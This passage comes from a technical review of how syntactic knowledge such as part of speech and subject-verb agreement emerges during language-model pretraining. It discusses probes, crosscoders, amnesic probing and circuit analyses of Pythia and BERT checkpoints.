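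This suggests that a smooth syntax curve may also be a sum of small breaks, one for each construction. The evidence is indirect, because POLCA measures how well the model predicts words and the labels describe only four tokens at a time, too few to capture most facts about sentence structure. The researchers also chose the final labels partly by hand. The method would be difficult to apply to a large model because it needs very frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment) and many computations with the Hessian.

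### Combining probes with geometric measures

Another approach is to track several signals at once and look for moments when they change together. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, combine linear probes with intrinsic dimension and the curvature of the loss. They estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ between each representation and its two nearest neighbours:

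$$\text{ID} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{r_2(x_i)}{r_1(x_i)}\right)^{-1}$$

In a space of many dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is hardly further away than its nearest, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two distances is small and the estimate is large. An average logarithm of 0.1 gives an estimate of 10 dimensions.

They measure curvature by dividing the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) by $\sqrt{r_{\text{eff}}}$, where $r_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of directions that share the curvature. A trace of 100 gives a score of 10 if a hundred directions share it equally and 100 if it is all in one direction. Their interpretation of this score is inconsistent. They associate curvature in few directions with abstraction, but such curvature produces high scores, which they associate with memorisation.

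The models learn from artificial sentences such as "noun139 transitive_verb8s noun40 preposition4 location2", and the program that generates these sentences records every part of speech and every role, such as agent or location. Aljaafari and colleagues report that the curvature collapses and the dimension stabilises at about the time probe scores for syntax and meaning rise, and that this pattern persists across architecture variants. Probes on untrained models scored near chance, which leaves more room to see a rise than in BERT, where a part-of-speech probe already scores over 60% before the model is trained.

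In *TRACE*, a companion paper on the software, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) detail one run, in which they trained a two-layer model on 50,000 such sentences for 70,000 steps. The probe's confidence rose early for agents and actions but kept fluctuating for locations and destinations. Several dips in confidence coincided with shifts in curvature and dimension. The dimension fell early and then rebounded, as it did around the structure onset in Chen's BERT, where it later declined again.

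The dips are hard to interpret. The software can apply a probe trained beforehand throughout the model's training. If this run used such a fixed probe, its confidence would fall whenever the representations rotated, even if a newly fitted probe could still recover the roles. With 128 sentences per batch, the model was also trained on each sentence about 180 times, which encourages memorisation far more than pretraining on billions of words does.

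The same researchers, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, obtained a different result for the components that handle semantic roles. In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, they report that these components emerge through gradual refinement rather than phase transitions.

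## Learned feature dictionaries that span several checkpoints

Researchers can only probe for properties they already have labels for. A probe for plural nouns may score equally well on a model that recognises plurals in general and on one that recognises only some common word endings. To build a feature dictionary, researchers train a small network to split a model's representations into recurring components without any labels, then work out what each component responds to. If one dictionary covers several checkpoints, they can follow each component through training.

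### How a crosscoder works

Crosscoders extend the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each representation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint produce different dictionaries of features, so feature 12 at one step has no connection with feature 12 at the next. A sparse crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a single dictionary for all the checkpoints.

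The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint $c$ and records the vector $x_c$ that one layer computes for each token. The crosscoder combines these vectors into one list of feature activations,

$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ sets negative values, and in some versions small ones, to zero. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's vector from this shared list:

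$$\hat{x}_c = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^{c}_{\text{dec}}$$

A feature $i$ therefore has one activation $f_i$ per token but a separate decoder vector $W^{c}_{\text{dec},i}$ for each checkpoint. In its basic form, training minimises

$$\sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i\,\lVert W^{c}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert$$

Minimizing the squared errors trains the crosscoder to reconstruct every checkpoint well. The other sum adds a penalty for each active feature in proportion to the length of its decoder vectors, which keeps the number of active features low.

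Because of this penalty, the length of a decoder vector indicates whether the model represents the feature at that checkpoint. Suppose a feature responds to plural nouns, which the model does not yet distinguish at step 512. A decoder vector for step 512 would increase the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training shrinks it towards zero. If the lengths at four successive checkpoints are 0.02, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, the feature appears between the second and third checkpoints and then persists. A feature's decoder vectors can point in different directions at different checkpoints, so it can still be tracked when the model's representations rotate.

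Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tested this interpretation with linear probes. For each feature, they trained a probe on each checkpoint's vectors to predict whether the feature was active. Longer decoder vectors went with lower probe loss, with an average correlation of −0.87. Decoder length therefore largely measures how decodable a feature is at a checkpoint, and it doesn't show whether the model uses the feature.

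### Choosing the checkpoints

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM that have about a billion parameters. Each crosscoder learned a dictionary of 16,384 features from middle-layer activations on 400 million tokens that matched the model's pretraining text.

Each crosscoder covered only two or three checkpoints, so the choice of checkpoints mattered a good deal. Bayazit and colleagues first measured accuracy on subject-verb agreement throughout training, then plotted the cosine similarity between the middle-layer vectors of every pair of checkpoints on the same test sentences. Unlike SVCCA, cosine similarity falls when the representations merely rotate, so some of the change they plotted may be rotation.

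| Model | Agreement accuracy | Similarity of activations | Checkpoints chosen, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens | shifts markedly over the same stretch | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | rises at 2 billion, mostly level after 33 billion | keeps changing until 3 trillion | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
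| BLOOM-1B | jumps at 6 billion, by different amounts in different languages, and levels off after 55 billion | small changes until 341 billion | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

The four Pythia checkpoints are steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. Steps 512 to 2,000 are also when the smaller Pythia models that Yao and colleagues studied learned agreement. A smaller bend in the accuracy curve at 1 billion tokens suggests the model learned agreement with irregular plurals before agreement across a distracting clause.

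Bayazit and colleagues tested the dictionaries by replacing the model's own vectors with the reconstructions and measuring how much the prediction loss rose. For the crosscoder that covers Pythia's last three chosen checkpoints, the loss rose by 0.03, 0.16 and 0.54, in order of training. Part of this trend arises because a less trained model has less predictive ability to lose, but the dictionary still misses the most at the final checkpoint, where any syntactic information learned late would be.

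### Scoring a feature's effect on agreement

To find out whether a feature helps the model choose a verb, Bayazit and colleagues estimated what happens to the choice when they set the feature to zero. After "The octopi", the correct continuation is "have" and the wrong one is "has". Their measure of error for a sentence beginning $x$ is

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

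The feature's indirect effect, $\mathrm{IE}$, is the value of $m$ with the feature set to zero minus its value with the feature intact. A positive effect means the feature helps. Ablating thousands of features one by one would take too long, so they approximated all the effects at once from the gradient of $m$, averaged over ten points between the feature's actual activation and zero.

They then compared checkpoints with a score called RelIE (relative indirect effect):

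$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}$$

A feature with effects of 0.1, 0.4 and 0 at three checkpoints gets scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0, so its influence is concentrated at the second checkpoint. The scores don't show how large the effects are. Because they use absolute values, they also don't distinguish helpful features from harmful ones.

To check RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues ablated ten important features per task one at a time and measured how the damage was split between two checkpoints. For Pythia, RelIE had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the measured split. RelIE estimates this same damage, so the correlation tests how good the approximation is. Relative decoder length, a more independent predictor, had a lower correlation of 0.787, and only 0.316 for sentences like "The granddaughters of every customer don't" when comparing the checkpoints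 at 128 million and 1 billion tokens. How strongly a checkpoint encodes a feature can therefore be a poor guide to how much its predictions depend on that feature, especially early in training.

### From word endings to plural nouns

Bayazit and colleagues took the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint and labelled them using the passages that activated them most. The table gives examples from the Pythia crosscoder for 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

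| Where the feature's effect is concentrated | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| 1 and 4 billion tokens | the endings "-ans" and "-ists"; plural nouns for professions in the arts |
| 1 and 286 billion tokens | "man"; "woman"; newlines |
| 4 billion tokens | regular plural nouns; plural nouns for people, such as "students"; compound nouns |
| 286 billion tokens | plural nouns in technical writing; nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions"; prepositions; names; newlines |

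They conclude that the model moves from detecting particular tokens to detecting more abstract grammatical classes, and that this continues after accuracy has levelled off. The evidence is strongest for the early part of this shift. Features for regular plurals as a class become important by step 2,000, when agreement accuracy is already above 90%. The evidence for the later part is more mixed, because two of the nine features specific to the final checkpoint respond to newlines and three to names. Among the hundred features with the largest effects, most of the important ones are shared between the checkpoints at 4 and 286 billion tokens, although many are specific to one of them.

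OLMo develops similarly over a longer period. A feature for plural nouns that describe people by job or attribute matters about equally at 33 billion and 3 trillion training tokens, but newline features remain among the most influential throughout.

Bayazit and colleagues report that, as BLOOM trains, language-specific features merge into features shared across languages. At 6 billion tokens, for example, one feature responds to main verbs in English only. The ten most influential features for number agreement overlap more between languages at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, especially among languages in Latin script. Hindi's features overlap less and respond to details of its grammar, such as verbal aspect and possessive markers.

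The published labels give some reason to doubt that the overlap is syntactic. On the agreement test that covers English and French, at least seven features specific to the final checkpoint appear on both languages' lists. Two of them respond to punctuation or brackets, and Bayazit and colleagues found no interpretable function for the other five. Some shared grammar is also present early, since a feature for plural nouns in several languages has most of its effect at 6 billion tokens.

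### When most features form

Ge and colleagues covered many more checkpoints with each dictionary. They trained crosscoders on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000, using a middle layer of the 160-million-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter models. The largest dictionary had 98,304 features.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features exist before training and respond to specific tokens. Their strength drops suddenly and recovers around step 128, then declines gradually. They exist for the same reason that a part-of-speech probe already scores well at step 0. Emergent features mostly begin to form around step 1,000, when Pythia's probe scores also start to rise. Some form abruptly and others gradually, and most then persist.

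Around step 1,000, most features also rotate until they are nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and they rotate more slowly afterward. This agrees with the large angles that van der Wal and colleagues measured between successive probe subspaces in Pythia. A crosscoder, however, can link a feature's old direction to its new one through the tokens on which the feature is active.

The onset near step 1,000 also appeared in two other Pythia seeds, in a GPT-2 model trained elsewhere, and when the dictionary used a different text corpus or only 16 checkpoints. The timing is approximate because Pythia has few checkpoints around that step, and the learning-rate warm-up may affect it.

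More complex features tend to peak later. Features that respond to whatever follows a particular token arise between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that recognise repeated sequences, or that stay active throughout a certain kind of text, appear mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 random features from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, so they explain only about a tenth of its variation.

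Their agreement experiment gives the most direct evidence on syntax. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", they estimated each feature's contribution to the choice of verb at every checkpoint. Features for plural nouns, including one specialised for plural subjects, emerged first. A feature for compound subjects and for the phrases that follow a noun came next, then two features that mark where such phrases end. This order fits the test results, in which models learn agreement across intervening words later than simple agreement. Removing a few dozen of the top features disrupted the model's preference for the right verb far more than removing the same number of random features.

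### Two stages of learning

Pythia's loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few new features have formed. Ge and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two phases. In the statistical learning phase, the model mainly learns how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Its predictions quickly approach these frequencies, and its loss approaches the lowest value possible from them alone. In the feature learning phase, the model forms sparse features and stores more of them than its vectors have dimensions, which is known as superposition.

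To follow this packing, they compute how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $W_i$ is the feature's decoder vector at one checkpoint and $\hat{W}_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. Two perpendicular features take up one dimension each. Three equally long features at 120° in a plane take up two thirds of a dimension each, which adds up to the plane's two dimensions. In Pythia, the total first falls and then rises, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues interpret the fall as the initialisation features being squeezed to make room.

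Chang and colleagues also found that early predictions resemble word and word-pair frequencies, so this account of the model's predictions is well supported. The claim that few features form early is less certain, because a crosscoder is trained to find components that are active on few tokens. It would poorly represent anything the model encodes on every token, such as how common the current word is.

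### How the dictionary affects the history it records

A crosscoder needs the activations of all its checkpoints at once, so memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor for a dictionary of three checkpoints. Such a dictionary can show that a feature matters at step 2,000 and not at step 512, but not whether the change was sudden.

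The size of the dictionary can make features seem to appear or disappear during training. Ge and colleagues found three features in the smaller Pythia that respond to long repeated passages, each present during a different period of training. Dictionaries of 6,144 to 98,304 features usually had one such feature active at any checkpoint after step 2,000, but larger dictionaries divided the training period among more of these features. Ge and colleagues call this splitting rare and find it mostly in features that are active often. Splitting happens because a feature has the same activation at every checkpoint, so if the model starts applying a concept to slightly different words, the crosscoder may need a new feature. In Bayazit's table, the regular plurals at 4 billion tokens and the technical plurals at 286 billion could be one developing category that the dictionary has split in two.

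Labelling features is also subjective, as Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge. They labelled theirs themselves, without seeing the RelIE scores. Both studies rely on the passages that activate a feature most, which may not represent its weaker activations. The feature for "man", for example, is also active on "manned aircraft". Selecting features by their effect on agreement also favours nouns, so the tables give little evidence of when other parts of syntax develop.

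### Loss gradients and syntactic probes

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use labels chosen in advance to train linear probes for twelve properties at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Four of the properties are syntactic: part of speech, dependency relation, dependency length and depth in the tree. The researchers then measure how sensitive the model's prediction loss is to changes along the directions the probes use.

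For each token, the gradient $g$ gives the direction in which a small change to the representation would raise the loss fastest. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the probe's $k$-dimensional subspace, the share of the squared gradient inside it is

$$\pi = \frac{\sum \lVert U^{T} g\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g\rVert^2}$$

In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random subspace of $k$ directions captures a share of $k/d$ on average. Wang and colleagues therefore compute $\log_2\big(\pi / (k/d)\big)$, where $\pi$ is the share that the measured subspace captures. They subtract the same quantity for a control task and call the difference Concept Energy. For example, with 15 directions out of 1,000, a random subspace captures 1.5% on average. If the part-of-speech subspace captures 6% and the control subspace 3%, the logarithms are 2 and 1, and the Concept Energy is 1.

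Wang and colleagues compared the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the steepest rise in probe selectivity. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. Across the two models, it came first in all 16 comparisons for non-syntactic properties but in only 4 of the 8 for the syntactic ones. When they instead dated Concept Energy by the step at which half its total had accumulated, it came first for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model.

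For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-410M, Concept Energy peaked at about step 357 and selectivity rose fastest at about step 297, but these steps are too close to separate at this checkpoint spacing. Accuracy on BLiMP's agreement tests rose fastest between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the probe seems to find grammatical number well before the model's choices reflect it. However, much of the probe's early rise may reflect the last word before the verb rather than the subject, because a baseline using only that word reached 84.7% accuracy and the probe exceeded it only after roughly step 1,000. Wang and colleagues caution that Concept Energy describes the gradient of the loss and is not evidence that the model uses a concept.

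## Interventions that test whether syntactic information is used

A probe trajectory shows when a property becomes decodable, but the model may start using that property much later, or never. Chen and colleagues tested for use by penalising syntactic attention in BERT during training. Most such experiments instead alter the information inside a fully trained model, and a few recent ones do this at successive checkpoints.

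### Three dates for one property

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees in number with "keys". Grammatical number is decodable from the training step at which a probe can tell plural subjects from singular ones. The model uses number once replacing the plural information with singular information makes "is" more probable. Number shows in behaviour once the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after plural subjects, and the reverse after singular ones.

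A model cannot use information that its representations lack. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, therefore treat extractability as necessary but not sufficient for use. With an ideal probe, and a test that a model can pass only by using number, number would have to become decodable first, then used, then visible in the test results, though these steps could occur at the same checkpoint. Real probes and tests are imperfect, so other orders can appear.

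| Order in the data | How it can arise |
|---|---|
| Decodable long before used | Even an untrained model's vectors identify words, so a probe can learn which nouns are plural |
| Decodable but never used | The representation carries the property as a by-product of something else |
| Used before visible | Number already shifts the odds between "is" and "are", but a general bias towards "is" outweighs it |
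| Visible before used | The model passes the test by a shortcut, such as matching the verb to the nearest noun |
| Used before decodable | The model reads the property in a form that a linear probe misses, or the probe had too few examples |

Accuracy can miss the case in the third row, for example when word frequency outweighs agreement in a minimal pair. A model that makes "is" four times as probable as "are" after singular subjects and twice as probable after plural ones gets every plural sentence wrong. But the model is already using the subject's number, since changing the subject from singular to plural halves the odds of "is".

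### Properties that the task did not need

The case in the second row does occur in practice. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. For a control version of the task, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help the network decide. They built two similar versions, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

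The researchers then probed the networks' sentence vectors for the property, using new sentences in which it did vary. The comparison networks learned from the same number of pairs, drawn from the full dataset. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for one architecture, a bidirectional LSTM that averages its vectors. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Network trained on ordinary pairs | Network trained on pairs where the property never varied |
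|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probe could not have memorised the answer for each word, because the words that carried the property differed between its training and test sentences. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors in networks trained on the full dataset, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82% to 61%. In artificial data, networks encoded a property well above chance even when it was noise with respect to the task.

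These networks were sentence classifiers. A language model needs grammatical number to predict verbs, so the result is not evidence that syntax goes unused in BERT or Pythia. It shows that a probe can return nearly the same score whether or not the network's task required the property. The role of the word vectors also suggests how this could happen in pretraining, since a model's word vectors could carry a property into later layers that don't use it.

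In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, the smallest of the main Pythia models, and followed the features that respond to plural nouns. Only some of these features affected the verb when altered. A probe for plurality could read all of them, including those that make no difference to agreement.

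When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the effective plural features from the subject's representation in prompts like "the men in the park", the model produced singular verbs. The corresponding features for singular nouns had much less influence. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the absence of a mark. They report similar results for two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

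### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the probe itself into a tool for intervention. If BERT uses part-of-speech information to predict words, they reasoned, then erasing that information from its representations should make its predictions worse. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run annotated sentences through BERT and store the representation of each word.
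2. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from these representations.
3. Project every representation onto the space of directions that the classifier ignores, so that this classifier can no longer tell the labels apart.
4. Train a new classifier on the altered representations and project again. Stop when a new classifier does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
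5. Pass the altered representations to the part of BERT that predicts words, and compare its accuracy with the original.

For a property with two values, the classifier has a single weight vector $\theta$, and the projection is

$$P = I - \frac{\theta\theta^{T}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

If $\theta = (1, 0)$, the vector $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$. After $k$ rounds, the altered representation is $h' = P_k \cdots P_2 P_1 h$.

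Removing any directions from BERT's representations might worsen its predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They count the property as used only if removing it worsens predictions more than the control does. The table gives accuracies, in per cent, for the condition that matches pretraining, where BERT has to predict a hidden word. Before any removal, its accuracy was 57.0% for the first three rows and 57.7% for the others.

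| Property removed | Directions removed, out of 768 | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removing random directions | Word prediction after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 240 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 675 | 78.3 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Dependency relation | all | 71.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Named entities | 95 | 90.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
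| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The coarse part-of-speech result is the clearest. Removing 240 random directions lowered BERT's score by about two points, while removing the part-of-speech directions lowered it by 24. Phrase boundaries were about as easy to decode, with 83% to 86% accuracy compared with roughly 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing them barely lowered BERT's score.

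The dependency result in this condition doesn't show whether BERT uses dependency information. The procedure removed every direction, so removing the same number of random directions had to give the same accuracy. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information matters, based on a second condition in which BERT sees the word it has to predict. There, removing dependency information reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, while removing random directions reduced it to 12.3%. But the procedure had removed 738 of the 768 directions, so little of BERT's representation was left to compare.

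Across the six properties, probe accuracy in that second condition had almost no correlation with the loss in word prediction (0.085). Elazar and colleagues take this as evidence that probing performance does not reflect importance. The phrase boundary results support that claim better than the correlation does, because six points cannot establish the absence of a correlation and the removals differ greatly in size. The differences in size are also why Elazar and colleagues do not rank the properties.

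BERT relied on part-of-speech information far more to predict some words than others. Without it, accuracy on hidden determiners fell from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT often replaced function words with content words, for example "rotate" instead of "and". Chiang and colleagues found that ALBERT learned to predict function words before content words, so BERT may first use part of speech for the words where it helps most, but the probe's average wouldn't show this.

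Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from one layer at a time and then ran the remaining layers. For masked words, a probe reads part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, yet removing it did the most damage around layer 3 and again at layer 12. Removing phrase boundaries did the most damage in the middle layers. A property can therefore look unused if researchers remove it after the model has used it. Since the layers where a property is easiest to read differ from those where the model needs it, there is no obvious reason to expect the property to become easy to read at the same training step as the model comes to need it.

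### Grammatical number in BERT

Word prediction is a broad test because nearly any information helps a model predict words a little. Lasri and colleagues chose a task that a model cannot solve without the property they remove. They took sentences from Wikipedia such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", hid the verb, and checked whether BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". They call an encoding functional if removing it makes BERT worse at this choice, and spurious if a probe can read it but the model does not rely on it.

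They first measured how much of the uncertainty about grammatical number a linear probe could eliminate. For nouns and visible verbs, the probe eliminated nearly all of it in every layer, as did a single probe trained on both. On their own, these results might suggest that BERT has one encoding of number throughout the network.

Removing grammatical number from BERT's representations by iterative projection showed that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number to choose the verb, but uses separate subspaces for nouns and verbs. Information about number moves from the subject to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence. A number probe trained on mixed words at each checkpoint could therefore produce one smooth curve even if BERT started using the two encodings at different times.

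### What else the projection removes

These conclusions depend on the projection removing the property and little else. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that this condition fails even in a setting designed to favour it, because the learned probe still gives some weight to other features. This limits every interpretation method that starts from such a probe.

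A two-dimensional example shows how the procedure can remove a feature the researcher meant to keep. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector encodes number and the second encodes whether the noun refers to a person. If the two are correlated in the annotated text, the classifier may learn $\theta = (3, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. Projecting out $\theta$ then turns $(1, 0)$, a vector with only number information, into $(0.1, -0.3)$. The remaining number information now lies along the same line as the information about persons. A second classifier can still predict number better than chance from that line, so the procedure deletes it too, and both features are gone after two rounds.

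Random directions are a poor control for this because they rarely coincide with the features that the classifier picks up by mistake. Elazar and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and added a second control. They attached a vector encoding the correct label to each of BERT's altered representations and trained a new output layer. If performance recovered, the missing label would account for the loss. For coarse parts of speech, performance rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. But the correct part of speech is a strong hint about a hidden word, and the unaltered representations did not supply it with certainty. The hint could also make up for the loss of unrelated information, so the recovery is weaker evidence than it seems.

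Removal can also understate a model's use of a property, because it deletes only what a linear classifier can find. Elazar and colleagues sometimes saw probes recover a property in later layers after they had removed it from an earlier one. If the model's predictions don't change after removal, it may still be using the property in a non-linear form.

Copying activations between sentences avoids many of the problems with deleting directions. The researcher runs the model on two sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, then replaces some of the activations in one run with those from the other. Information that the sentences share stays the same, and the copied values are ones the model actually produces.

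### The agreement circuit in Pythia

Yao and colleagues used both replacement by averages and exchange to follow subject-verb agreement through pretraining. They studied one run of Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M with different seeds. Their sentences have a phrase between the subject and verb, as in "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". They used 400 such pairs to find the relevant components and another 192 to evaluate them.

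A model gets a pair right only if it prefers the correct verb in both sentences. No model reached 2% accuracy through step 512, because all of them preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. The median accuracy of the ten runs was 96.9% at step 2,000 (range 88.5% to 100%) and 91.7% at the end of training. Pythia-1B fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. Its late errors involve nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb.

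To measure the strength of agreement and not just its success, they define the agreement gap. Let $b$ be one sentence of a pair and $s$ the other, with correct verbs $\ell_b$ and $\ell_s$. Averaged over pairs, the gap is

$$G^{b} = \mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{p(\ell_b \mid b)}{p(\ell_s \mid b)}, \qquad G^{s} = \mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{p(\ell_b \mid s)}{p(\ell_s \mid s)}$$

In a model that has learned agreement, $G^b$ is positive and $G^s$ is negative. For Pythia-1B at the end of training, they are 3.48 and −3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. The gap hardly changed after step 2,000 in either model size.

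Two scores then measure how far the gap depends on a set of components $C$, which can contain neurons, attention heads or both. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when $C$ takes its average activity over many sentences. Sufficiency is how far the gap moves towards that of the other sentence when $C$ takes the activity that it has there:

$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^{b}}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

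Averaging the activity of the final circuit that Yao and colleagues isolated in Pythia-1B reduces the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so necessity is $(3.48 - 0.76)/3.48$, or 78%. Copying in the circuit's activity from the other sentence changes the gap to −2.29, so sufficiency is $(3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48)$, or 83%. Changing only these components has an effect close to that of changing the subject from singular to plural.

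### Fewer neurons and a different head

At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons that act on the subject by multiplying each neuron's activity by the gradient of the gap with respect to it. This estimates how strongly the neuron supports the right verb. They then counted how many of the top-ranked neurons they needed before necessity and sufficiency both reached 50%:

$$k_{50} = \min\{\,k : \min(\mathrm{Nec}(C_k),\ \mathrm{Suff}(C_k)) \ge 50\%\,\}$$

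Here $C_k$ is the set of the top $k$ neurons. They also scored every attention head at the last word before the verb, where the model makes its prediction. The table gives the neuron counts, with the median over the ten Pythia-410M runs, and the scores of three heads in Pythia-1B. A head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency, in per cent.

| Step | Neurons, Pythia-1B | Neurons, Pythia-410M (median) | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
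|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 473 | 49.4 | 30.7 | below 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 154 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 51 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 20 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 16 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 22 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

Early in training, agreement depends on hundreds of neurons, but by step 8,000 about nine tenths of them are no longer needed. Most of the neurons needed later were already needed earlier. For example, all 21 neurons that Pythia-1B needs at step 18,000 were among the 42 it needed at step 8,000. The number of neurons needed does not fall steadily in every run. Two ordinary runs needed more than twice as many at the end as at their lowest count, and in the two unstable PolyPythias runs the count rebounded sharply at the loss spikes.

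Two heads in layer 15 of Pythia-1B control agreement at first, and a head in layer 13 replaces them between steps 8,000 and 50,000. Yao and colleagues copied each neuron's activity from the other sentence while holding one head fixed, to measure how much of the neuron's effect passed through that head. As the heads changed, neurons that had mostly worked through head 7 of layer 15 came to work through the layer 13 head. The layer 15 heads take number almost entirely from the subject, but by the end the layer 13 head takes part of it from the preposition, similar to the detour through another word that Lasri and colleagues found in BERT.

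Results vary more in the smaller models. All ten runs of Pythia-410M relied on a small set of late heads, but none kept the same top three from step 2,000 to the end. The leading head changed in six runs, including the two unstable ones. Reorganisation of some kind is therefore common, but the complete handover in Pythia-1B is one of several outcomes.

### The final circuit

Yao and colleagues then reduced the last checkpoint of Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and the layer 13 head. Ten of the neurons respond at the subject. They are active on plural nouns and close to zero on singular nouns and non-nouns, which fits the one-sided marking that Solinsky and Pakhomov describe in a smaller Pythia. The head carries the result to the last word before the verb, where three neurons favour the correct verb form and five work against it. Switching off those five widens the gap by about 25%.

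Within the head, grammatical number passes through one of 256 directions. Averaging the activity along this direction is about as harmful as averaging the whole head (71% necessity against 67%), and averaging the other 255 directions does no harm.

The circuit was found with one type of sentence and tested on others. Sufficiency stayed between 78% and 89% on sentences with relative clauses, sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and examples taken from Wikipedia. It also held for subjects and verbs absent from the original sentences. An adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", reduced sufficiency to 42%, perhaps because the final neurons depend on a noun coming immediately before the verb.

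### Stable algorithms and changing parts

The components that Pythia models use also change during pretraining in other tasks. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters throughout pretraining. They looked for the smallest set of connections between components that preserves at least 80% of a model's performance when they corrupt all the other connections.

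Their most detailed example tests whether the model picks the right name, not agreement. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In Pythia-160M, one head began copying the right name after 4 billion tokens (about step 1,900) and abruptly stopped at 30 billion (about step 14,300), but performance stayed high because other heads compensated.

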